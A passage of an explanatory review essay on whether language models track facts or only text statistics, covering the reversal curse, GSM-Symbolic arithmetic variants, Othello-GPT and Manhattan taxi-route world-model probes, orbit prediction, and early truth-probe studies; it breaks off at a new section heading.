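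Later work traced the reversal curse largely to the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, with names kept intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They argue that more text alone won't solve the problem, since most facts are rare and may appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens.

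In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models repaired in this way and found little evidence that they had learned the fact itself rather than just a sentence about it. The models appeared to store the forward and reverse directions as separate records, so the repair had added a second record. Each record still carries information about who composed what, but in a form tied to word order.

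(Not every failure to turn a sentence around is a mistake. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". All whales are mammals, for example, but a model that concluded that all mammals are whales would be worse off.)

A reasoning model may be able to get around the reversal curse even if it still stores each fact in only one direction. Asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it could list famous actors, recall each one's mother, and stop at Tom Cruise. A high score from a current model on these questions would therefore be hard to interpret.

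### School arithmetic with the numbers changed

The best-known evidence that models copy familiar solutions comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. A pupil who can solve the original should also solve the new versions. In a separate test, they added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

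The results for four of the 25 models, in percent correct, were:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were matching problems to solutions they had seen in training. The kiwi error supports this, since it follows the patterns of textbook problems, where nearly every number has a use and "but five of them" usually leads to a subtraction.

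The evidence from new names and numbers is much weaker. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change in accuracy. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and the larger numbers explained the drop for about half of the eight. Only two models had results for which they found no better explanation than the repetition of learned patterns. They didn't retest the irrelevant clauses, and all their models were fairly small and no longer recent. Mirzadeh and colleagues had conceded that their drops would not be significant under a different set of statistical assumptions.

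Newer models lose little when only the names and numbers change. In *GSM-SEM* (2026), Singh, Tu and colleagues at Oracle measured losses of 0.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.3 for GPT-5 with its medium reasoning setting, and 2.2 for o3. They also rewrote the stories while keeping the arithmetic, so that a plague infecting a town might become a rumour spreading through it. When the story changed as well as the names and numbers, GPT-5 lost 7.6 points. Part of that loss comes from how they chose the problems rather than from the old weakness. They discarded many of the rewritten versions that three other models had all solved, which left a harder set.

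Irrelevant material also does less harm than it used to. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) took the same 100 problems and altered them in several ways, to increasing degrees. Only GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker models, collapsed when distracting context was added, and the stronger models handled most changes to format and wording.

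So a critic who cited GSM-Symbolic in 2024 as evidence about language models in general was probably describing the smaller models of the time. It would be rash to conclude that newer models have learned arithmetic as a pupil does, because the templates have been public for two years and developers can train on similar problems. These problems also test method rather than factual knowledge, so a model could solve all of them and still name Sydney as the capital of Australia.

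### Errors that stay close to the truth

If the errors follow the facts, wrong answers should tend to be nearly right. In an example from *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 had to count the letters in a 29-letter string and answered 30. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to "30" being much more common in text than "29". But "10" and "100" are more common still, so frequency alone doesn't explain why GPT-4 answered 30 rather than one of those. The count seems to have narrowed the answer to numbers near 29, and frequency then favored the nearest round number.

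In another example, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 numbers to multiply by 7/5 and then increase by 31. It got none of them exactly right, but that score doesn't show how far off its answers were. For an input of 328, GPT-4 answered 457.6, about 7 percent below the correct result of 490.2. A model that had just fallen back on the familiar formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit would have answered 622.4.

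An error suggests that a model is following the facts only if it is close to the right answer in the relevant respect. When GPT-4 decoded a sentence about film-making in Indonesia, it wrote "Indianapolis". The two words have similar spellings, which is what matters in a cipher, but the places are on opposite sides of the world. If it had written "Malaysia", the error would have followed geography.

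Confusions between similar things present the same difficulty as the example of St. Louis and the capital of Missouri. A model that mixes up Norway and Sweden may be responding to the countries or only to the similar words people use about them. Smerdon's example has the same problem, because North and Hicks both won the Nobel prize and wrote about economic history.

Few published tests seem to address this directly, even from 2025 and 2026. One reason is that most benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, so a model that is three kilometres out on the distance between two villages gets the same zero as one that is 4,000 kilometres out. Much of the better evidence about geography comes from researchers looking for maps of space inside the networks.

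### Do models have views about facts or about phrasings?

A person who is 90 percent sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia should be about as sure when the question is reworded or asked in Thai. If a model's confidence changes a lot with the wording, it may have a separate degree of belief, or credence, for each sentence rather than a single credence about Canberra.

Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, makes this objection. He argues that credences in language models "attach to phrasings rather than propositions". (A proposition is what two sentences with the same meaning have in common.) When a model estimates how likely a driver is to have an accident in the rain, on his view, the figure reflects how often similar sentences occurred in the training text, so a synonym or a translation can change it. A proper credence also has to respect what follows from what. If *A*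 implies *B*, then

$$P(A)\le P(B)$$

so a model that is 90 percent sure that a certain town is in France must be at least 90 percent sure that it is in Europe.

Soru reports no experiments, but others have found inconsistency of this kind. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues gave BERT and similar models different wordings of the same factual statement with the answer left blank, and the answers often disagreed. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that larger multilingual models were more accurate about facts in most languages but no more consistent between languages. Those models are old and small, but Długosz and colleagues cite studies of later ones in which trivial changes, such as a different separator or letter case, drastically altered the output. Coda-Forno and colleagues found separate records for forward and reverse facts, which also fits Soru's description rather well.

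Some of the variation is harmless, however. The probability a model gives to "Paris" after "The capital of France is" depends partly on how likely a writer is to put the name there rather than a phrase such as "a city on the Seine". Rewording the prompt can change that likelihood without changing the correct answer. To measure the model's credence, a researcher would have to compare the probabilities of only the rival answers, or have the model judge whether a complete statement is true.

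People don't meet Soru's standard either. They answer a question differently when it is put in terms of survival rates than when it is put in terms of the equivalent death rates, and many rank a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts. We don't conclude that they have views only about sentences. Inconsistency also comes in degrees, and if a model gave the same answer to nine out of ten wordings of a question, it would be hard to describe it as having only a separate credence for each wording.

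Soru says he would be wrong if a language model's credences stayed coherent through paraphrase and translation and took account of cases that the model had to infer. He thinks that current models fail much simpler tests. He writes that when a user says a car needs washing and the car wash is 100 metres away, they frequently advise walking there. Most text associates short distances with walking, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. He gives no figures for how often this happens.

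### A test that separates the explanations

A good test needs questions like the earlier ones about Canberra and Mongolia, where the most common answer in text is false or hardly any text gives the true one. Researchers would have to search the training text to count how often each answer appears, which is possible only for the few models whose developers have released it. They would then ask each question in several wordings and languages, and record how often the model is wrong and which wrong answers it gives.

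They would also need to know what the model outputs when it has no evidence. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to find out. The model has to identify which of 26 possible shifts produced a string of random letters. The string contains no evidence for any of them, so a regular preference for, say, a shift of 3 must come from the model. With geography, one could ask for the distance between two invented villages. If the answer is usually around 40 kilometres, then an answer of 41 for two real villages 38 kilometres apart does not show that the model tracks the real distance.

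The two influences could then go into one equation. For a question *q* with the true answer *a*\*, let *t*(*a*, *q*) be how strongly the training text associates the answer *a* with the question, and let *d*(*a*, *a*\*) be how far *a* is from the truth. A simple model of the answers is

$$P(a\mid q)\propto \exp\big(\beta_T\,t(a,q)-\beta_F\,d(a,a^*)\big)$$

Once *t* is in the equation, β<sub>*F*</sub> should be close to zero if the text-statistics explanation is right, and clearly positive if the fact-encoding explanation is right. As an invented example, suppose a bridge opened in 1987, and two of the possible wrong answers are 1989 and 2000. If *t* is one unit higher for 2000 than for 1989, β<sub>*T*</sub> is 1 and β<sub>*F*</sub> is 0.2 per year, the model will write 1989 about 3.3 times as often as 2000. If β<sub>*F*</sub> is zero instead, it will write 2000 about 2.7 times as often as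 1989. The weak point is *t*, because β<sub>*F*</sub> will come out too high if *t* misses some of the ways in which text links the bridge to the late 1980s.

TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, covers cases where common text is false. It has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as whether cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. The best model, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58 percent of them, compared with 94 percent for people. But "I have no comment" counted as truthful, and only 21 percent of the model's answers were both true and informative. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, as one would expect if they had become better at reproducing what people write.

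Lin and her co-authors had removed many questions that GPT-3 got right, so the 58 percent is a poor guide to its general accuracy. The false answers also don't show what the network encoded. Training rewards predicting a popular error wherever people write it, and, as Berglund and colleagues remark about their own test, a model might have inferred the truth without stating it. Later chatbots did much better. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before training on human ratings and much better after it. The questions and reference answers have now been public for five years, so a current model may score well just because it was trained on them.

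Another experiment from *Embers of Autoregression* comes closest to directly testing the case where the true answer is rare. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in ordinary sentences by a letter or two so that the sentences no longer made sense, then encoded them in rot-13. GPT-4 decoded the last word of "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" as "own". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the ordinary word more often than the correct one. In terms of Bayes' rule, the coded letters might favour "owl" by 50 to 1, but if "own" is 1,000 times as common in that position, it is still 20 times as likely.

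The error in that example followed the statistics of text, but the cipher also influenced it, since "own" differs from "owl" by one letter and many other words could have ended the sentence. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for dates, distances or populations in the leading models of 2026.

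## Whether models encode how things in the world are arranged

Wrong answers give only indirect evidence about what a network contains. Researchers can also run text through the network, record its activations (the numbers that each layer computes), and check whether they are arranged as things in the world are. If a network encodes where French cities are, its activations for "Lyon" and "Marseille" should differ in a way that matches the roughly 280 kilometres between the two cities.

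### What counts as a world model

People use "world model" for anything from common sense to a full simulation of events. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a narrower definition that experimenters can test.

Take a robot vacuum cleaner. Its camera produces an image of the living room, and a network turns the image into commands for the motors. Somewhere in between, the network might encode the robot's position on a floor plan. Let *w* be the state of the room, α(*w*) the camera image, *f*₁ the first part of the network's computation, and φ(*w*) the robot's position on the plan. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function *g* such that

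$$g(f_1(\alpha(w)))=\varphi(w)$$

so that *g* reads the position off the activations. A complicated *g* could work out the position from the image by itself, and its success would then tell us little about the network.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function reads the position directly off the input. If a sign in every image gave the robot's coordinates, finding them in the activations would not be surprising. The world model is "emergent" only if the position isn't already contained in the output the model is trained to produce. It is "causal" if the encoded position affects the motor commands. They expect a general-purpose system to have at most "local" world models, which work only for some kinds of input.

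The definition doesn't require the network to predict what would happen if the robot moved. Good performance alone doesn't meet the definition, because a program could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe by looking up the list of moves in a table, without having a model of the game.

Researchers usually look for *g* by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Suppose the position is in the first half of the activations, while the later layers use only the second half. The probe would work perfectly, but erasing the position would not affect the output. A probe can easily succeed on information the network doesn't use, because the activations for one token may contain thousands of numbers, and some weighted sum of them may well match a simple property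 by accident.

To check a probe's result, researchers can train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which shows how much the probe can get from the input when the network has learned nothing. They can also edit the encoding and see whether the model's output changes to match.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment to use both checks is about the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the colours on the board from a list of moves takes some effort.

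Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network with the same design as GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move was a single token, such as E6, and the network started with random vectors for all 60 tokens, so nothing in the input indicated that B4 is next to C4 or that there was a board at all. After training, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To test whether it had memorized games, they trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was 0.02 percent.

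They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26.2 percent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Even random weights preserve some information about which moves have occurred, so this control does better than guessing. The gap between the two error rates suggests that the board meets the "learned" condition reasonably well.

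Finally, Li and colleagues changed the network's activations partway through a game. For example, if E6 held a white disc, they adjusted the activations until the probe classified that square as black. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its predicted moves with the moves that would be legal with a black disc there. Across 1,000 such cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Measured against the same legal moves, the network's predictions from before the change contained an average of 2.68 errors.

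They repeated the test with 1,000 edited boards that no legal game could produce, and the average fell to 0.06 errors. This result is especially hard to explain by associations between moves, because no game in the training data could have linked those boards to any next move.

Only probes with an extra layer of their own could read the board well. Linear probes, which just take weighted sums, were wrong about at least 20 percent of squares. This left some suspicion that the more complex probes were working out part of the board state themselves rather than reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier probes had been trained to read the wrong property. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"),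 rather than whether it is black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a weighted sum can't correct for that change. When they trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose from about 75 percent to 99.6 percent.

Editing the board also became much simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added a multiple of a single vector **d** to the activations **x** in each layer:

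$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

The encoded board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it uses shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. However, editing the encoded board still changed the network's moves in these positions, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

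In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of model on Othello, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all of them made illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes, so they looked for a linear map to line up one network's activations with another's. They report up to 99 percent accuracy, even without matched pairs to start from, and consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided.

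This is good evidence that different networks end up with a similar structure. But they all learned from the same lists of moves, so the shared structure could come from the lists rather than the board. Editing a network's representation of the board is still better evidence, because it connects the structure to a board and to how the network uses it.

Othello-GPT was trained only on tokens and their order, yet it encoded the board and used it to predict moves. This refutes the general claim that a system trained to predict sequences can't contain a model of whatever produced them. The octopus might have learned the layout of the islands in a similar way by tapping the cable.

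### Programs that move a robot

The Communications of the ACM news article *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes a similar experiment by Charles Jin and Martin Rinard on the meaning of computer programs. They trained a language model on programs in Karel, a simple language for controlling a robot, together with each program's inputs and outputs. Early in training, the model produced random instructions. About halfway through, its programs had the right syntax but moved the robot incorrectly. About three-quarters of the way through, it wrote correct programs for more than 90 percent of prompts.

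Jin and Rinard also trained a probe to read facts such as which way the robot was facing. This probe could have learned what the instructions do and worked out the direction itself, rather than reading it from the model. To test for this, Jin changed the meanings of the instructions, as if "turn left" turned the robot to the right. A probe that did its own calculation should have adapted to the new meanings, but this one didn't.

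The control makes it likely that the direction was in the model's activations, but it doesn't show that the model used the direction to choose its next instruction. An edit to those activations can show whether it did.

### Maps and dates in models trained on ordinary text

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether Llama 2, a family of language models trained on ordinary text, encodes where places are. They ran the names of tens of thousands of places through the models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. The probes worked well on places they hadn't been trained on. Similar probes could predict dates from the names of historical figures, works of art and news headlines.

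A probe might place Avignon roughly right only because the name looks French. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also left whole countries out of the probes' training data. The probes then did worse, tending to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in exactly the right place. We would expect this if the models had a rough map and the probes had learned to read only parts of it.

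Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that the map might have been in the text already. Counts of which words occur together are known to contain a rough linear model of many things, including geography. Suppose someone counts the newspaper articles that mention each pair of four French cities (the numbers are invented):

| | Paris | Lyon | Marseille |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lille | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Paris | | 60 | 40 |
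| Lyon | | | 80 |

If cities that are closer together share more articles, the only possible order along a line is Lille, Paris, Lyon, Marseille, or the reverse. Anyone could work this out from the counts of shared articles without knowing that the names refer to cities. A network trained on the articles might encode the order only because it stored those counts.

This is a fair objection to citing Gurnee and Tegmark's result as evidence against the text-statistics explanation. If word counts contain a rough map, a probe should find one under either explanation, so finding it is little evidence for one over the other. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to show that the network's map is more accurate than the one in the word counts, or that editing the network's map changes the network's answers about distances and directions.

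This objection affects how much of the work we credit to the network, not whether the network tracks facts about the world. Articles mention Lyon and Marseille together partly because the cities are near each other, so the text carries information about them to the network much as light carries information about a landscape to a camera. A photograph still shows a mountain even though the light already carried the mountain's shape.

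Othello is different because the colours on the board are not a simple function of the move list, so the network had to compute them.

### A city inferred from distances

In the 2024 paper *Connecting the Dots*, Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues tested whether a language model could work out a fact that its new training data never stated. They further trained GPT-3.5 on statements of the distances between known cities and one identified only as City 50337. Afterwards, without being given the distances in the prompt or writing out any reasoning, the model could say that City 50337 was Paris and answer other questions about it, such as which country it was in.

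In principle, distances to three known cities are enough to locate an unnamed one. A city about 340 kilometres from London lies somewhere on a circle around London. If it is also about 1,050 kilometres from Madrid, it must be at one of the two points where that circle crosses a second circle around Madrid. A third distance, about 880 kilometres from Berlin, leaves only Paris. No single distance identifies the city, so the model has to combine information from separate pieces of training data.

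The experiment doesn't show that the model used geometry to identify the city as Paris. Many websites list the distances between large cities, so the original training may already have linked "340 kilometres from London" with Paris. Even so, the model had to connect several such distances to one new name and then use what it had learned about Paris elsewhere, which is much more than repeating phrases. A small town whose distances nobody has published would make a better test. Treutlein and colleagues also found that this kind of inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex structures.

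### The taxi model and its impossible streets

The main evidence on the other side comes from a model that learned to give directions in Manhattan. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a weakness in some earlier tests: a high rate of legal moves can be very weak evidence of a world model. Its example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the grid is full. A program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99 percent of the time because columns are hardly ever full.

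Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests. The first, compression, checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The second, distinction, uses routes that end at different intersections and checks whether the model recognizes which continuations are possible from one but not the other.

Researchers represented Manhattan as a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained neural networks on sequences that gave the start, the destination and then the turns, such as "N NW NE". One network learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Another learned from noisy versions of these routes, which simulated traffic changing the best route, and a third from random walks through the streets.

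The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Between 96 and 99 percent of their routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time. Linear probes could identify the current intersection in more than 90 percent of cases. But the first two networks scored only 0.10 and 0.05 out of 1 on compression. The one trained on random walks scored almost perfectly on distinction but only 0.50 on compression.

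Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that the third network's directions implied. Their procedure added a nonexistent street only when it couldn't fit a route to the map without one. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. A network with a good map could have produced these flaws through a few random errors, so they added random errors to correct routes at the rate the network made them. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

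Detours revealed the same weakness. The network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99 percent of the time without detours, but 69 percent when a random legal turn replaced 1 percent of its choices, and 8 percent when 10 percent were replaced. The network trained on random walks was much more robust, with 74 percent of its routes valid even when detours replaced 75 percent of its turns.

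In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a new network on the shortest routes and got nearly the same results, with 0.11 on compression and 69 percent valid routes with 1 percent detours. They then trained networks to predict several turns ahead and added a penalty to keep the predictions consistent with the network's later activations. Their best version scored 0.14 and 73 percent, so predicting further ahead helped only a little.

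### A good map and a lost driver

In the preprint *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue that the network trained on random walks had an accurate map but went wrong because it failed to keep track of its position. They looked inside the network instead of reconstructing a map from its routes.

The researchers computed a vector for each intersection by averaging the network's activations from moments when the taxi was there. Using these vectors, they could identify 99.6 percent of intersections at least nine times out of ten. To test whether the network used the vectors, they chose two intersections next to the same destination that required different moves to reach it, such as north from one and west from the other. While the taxi was at the first, they subtracted its vector and added the vector for the second. For 94 percent of intersections, the network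 then made the correct move for the second intersection in more than half of the trials.

The network also encodes many of the streets. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the vector for an intersection, gave the network a legal move, and checked which intersection's vector grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77 percent of streets and in the top five for 93 percent. The network separately encodes the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed that information, the moves stayed legal but the taxi seldom reached distant destinations.

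The errors come from how the network stores its map. It packs more than 4,500 intersection vectors mostly into about 240 dimensions, so the vectors overlap, and activating one partly activates others. Usually the correct one is clearly strongest. But when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination, the signal for its true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not where the taxi is. Such situations make up 0.1 percent of the training data but 5.4 percent of the test that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map.

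Beckmann and colleagues confirmed this by adding the vector for the true intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

The edits are strong evidence that Vafa and colleagues were wrong about what this network contains, and a map reconstructed from behaviour can't provide evidence of this kind. But the network failed many of the compression tests even with constant reminders of where it was, so it was still far from using its map reliably.

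Their own measurements also support the original criticism for the other two networks:

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes with 10% random detours | Intersections identified inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The first two columns of results are from Vafa and colleagues, and the last is from Beckmann and colleagues. An intersection counts in the last column only if the method identifies it at least 90 percent of the time, which is stricter than the average accuracy used for the earlier probes. The two networks trained on shortest routes encode direction but only fragments of a map, yet they produced nearly perfect routes.

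The random walks also supplied far more data, but quantity can't be the whole explanation. The noisy routes contained about 14 times as many tokens as the plain shortest routes, and the network trained on them was about 17 times as large, yet its compression score was lower. Random walks reveal parts of the map that efficient routes leave out. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. The network trained on random games passed their tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly and failed immediately when they introduced unexpected moves.

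### Orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the geometry of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force between two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*:

$$F=\frac{G\,m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same step. They simulated planets orbiting a sun and trained a network on the sequences of positions. It predicted the paths accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data.

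The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet at each point. A network that had encoded Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to learn this, but this one predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fit its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed depending on which part of the data they used.

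This was one case of a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. It measures how a network generalizes from small amounts of new data. In Othello, for example, researchers could label every board position 0 or 1 at random, train the network on a few of the labels, and repeat this with many sets of labels. Two different lists of moves, *x* and *x*′, can lead to the same board. If *m*(*x*) is the label that the retrained network gives to *x*, and φ(*x*) is the board that *x* leads to, the test estimates

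$$P\big(m(x)=m(x')\mid \varphi(x)=\varphi(x')\big)$$

which should be close to 1 for a network that treats the two lists as the same position. A companion measure checks that the network doesn't also give the same label to different boards. In practice, the networks tended to group boards by which next moves were legal.

The orbit result is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without encoding underlying causes. But it doesn't show that the network failed to track the planets. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so each planet followed a regular path that Kepler's geometry was enough to predict. A planet's own mass also has almost no effect on its orbit, so the training data contained little information about one of the two masses in Newton's law. That could explain errors in the strength of the force, but not a law that looks nothing like Newton's. Training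 leads a network to encode whatever helps it predict, and forces may not have helped here.

The inductive bias probe also measures what a network does after further training, which may differ from what it uses for its original task. Vafa and colleagues chose this because people adapt such models to new tasks. But a tendency to group positions by their legal moves doesn't rule out a detailed map. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar vectors, but nearly every intersection could still be told apart from the others. They think the grouping protects the network, because if it confuses two such intersections, its next turn will still be legal.

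### From small networks to large language models

Othello-GPT and the taxi networks show what training on sequences can produce, but they are poor guides to how often training a chatbot produces the same results. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and the rules never change. Every move in the training data was legal, and the network had nothing else to learn. Chatbots are trained on text about the world, which is full of mistakes, leaves most things out, and covers millions of subjects, some in only a few documents.

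Text also resembles the less favourable training data. People write for a purpose, as champions play to win and taxi drivers take short routes, so they rarely write down what everyone knows or nobody needs. If training on efficient routes produced only fragments of a map of Manhattan, training on ordinary text might produce only fragments of a map of the world. On the other hand, a large language model learns about Paris from timetables, novels, history books and weather reports, and this variety might help it as random walks helped the taxi network. Studying Othello can't settle which effect is stronger.

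Training on language first doesn't seem to help with the game. Yuan and Søgaard compared models already trained on ordinary text with copies that started from random weights, and the copies often did better. When trained on all the championship games, GPT-2 had an error rate of 13.6 percent if it had learned from text first and 5.6 percent if it hadn't.

The failures don't necessarily apply to other models either. The taxi networks had between about 90 million and 1.5 billion parameters, learned only from turns, and had no post-training. They couldn't write out their reasoning or look at a street map.

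Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to some large language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 on compression. This is direct evidence about real language models, though all the models date from 2024 or earlier. A newer model that reasons in writing could list the remaining arrangements and check each clue against them, so it might score much higher even if what it encodes before it starts to write hasn't changed.

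Ben Levinstein, who co-wrote *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, told Communications of the ACM that he thinks language models build world models, but that "they aren't master world models". He describes these world models as hypotheses about how some parts of the world work, which operate alongside shallower rules of thumb. His description fits the late stages of Othello games and is close to what Li, Viégas and Wattenberg mean by a local world model.

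A large language model can also encode a fact but fail to use it in time. Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University traced how models name the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The models readily identified Stevie Wonder, but if they did so at too late a layer, too few layers remained to look up his mother, and the answer was wrong. Larger models had the same problem because they tended to use the first half of their layers to find the first fact, however many layers they had.

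## Whether models distinguish truth from falsehood and know what they do not know

A network could encode where Lyon is and still contain nothing that marks "Lyon is in Spain" as false. This matters for the bullshit critique because if a network has no internal difference between true and false sentences, truth could hardly affect which ones it writes. Since 2022, researchers have looked for such a difference, mostly by training probes.

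### Training a probe to read truth

To train a truth probe, a researcher starts with a list of statements that are indisputably true, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", or indisputably false, such as "Rome is the name of a country". The researcher runs each statement through the model and records one layer's activations at the last word, because only the activations there can include information from the whole sentence. The probe receives only these activations, not the text. It is trained to give values near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones, and the researcher then tests it on new statements.

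In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this with about 6,000 statements on six subjects, including animals, companies and inventions. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) recounts that they used two small models from Meta and trained each probe on five subjects before testing it on the sixth, so a probe couldn't do well on animals just by memorizing facts about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a model with 33 billion parameters. Their best probes correctly classified 69 to 88 percent of the statements on the original six subjects, depending on the subject and the layer. The probes reached about 97 percent on an added set about capitals, which overlapped with the one about cities.

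Collin Burns and colleagues had published a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe gives these the values *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, its penalty is

$$(1-p^{+}-p^{-})^2+\min(p^{+},p^{-})^2$$

The first term is zero when the two values add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term penalizes hedging. It is 0.25 when both statements get 0.5, and almost zero when they get 0.99 and 0.01. Truth does not appear in the formula, so the method works only if truth is the property that fits the formula most easily. Accuracy was often over 80 percent, but only 62.1 percent for GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same basic design as a chatbot.

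### What the word "not" did to the early probes

Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained almost no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann took probes trained on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from over 80 percent to between 37 and 41 percent, which is worse than chance. They then trained new probes on the affirmative version of every test sentence and on 550 negated statements about companies, but these probes still classified only 53 to 60 percent of the negated facts correctly.

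The probes that used Burns's method did no better, with accuracies between 50 and 57 percent, even though their penalties were tiny. In the last layer, the probes gave sentences without a negation an average value of 0.968 and sentences with one an average of 0.035. They had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies the formula almost perfectly.

Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier that was trained on pictures of cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and so labels a cow on a beach a camel. A truth probe can go wrong in the same way, because many properties coincide with truth on any list of undisputed statements. It might detect whether a sentence is both true and commonly believed, or both true and written in the style of Wikipedia, and score just as high on the list.

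### A direction for truth

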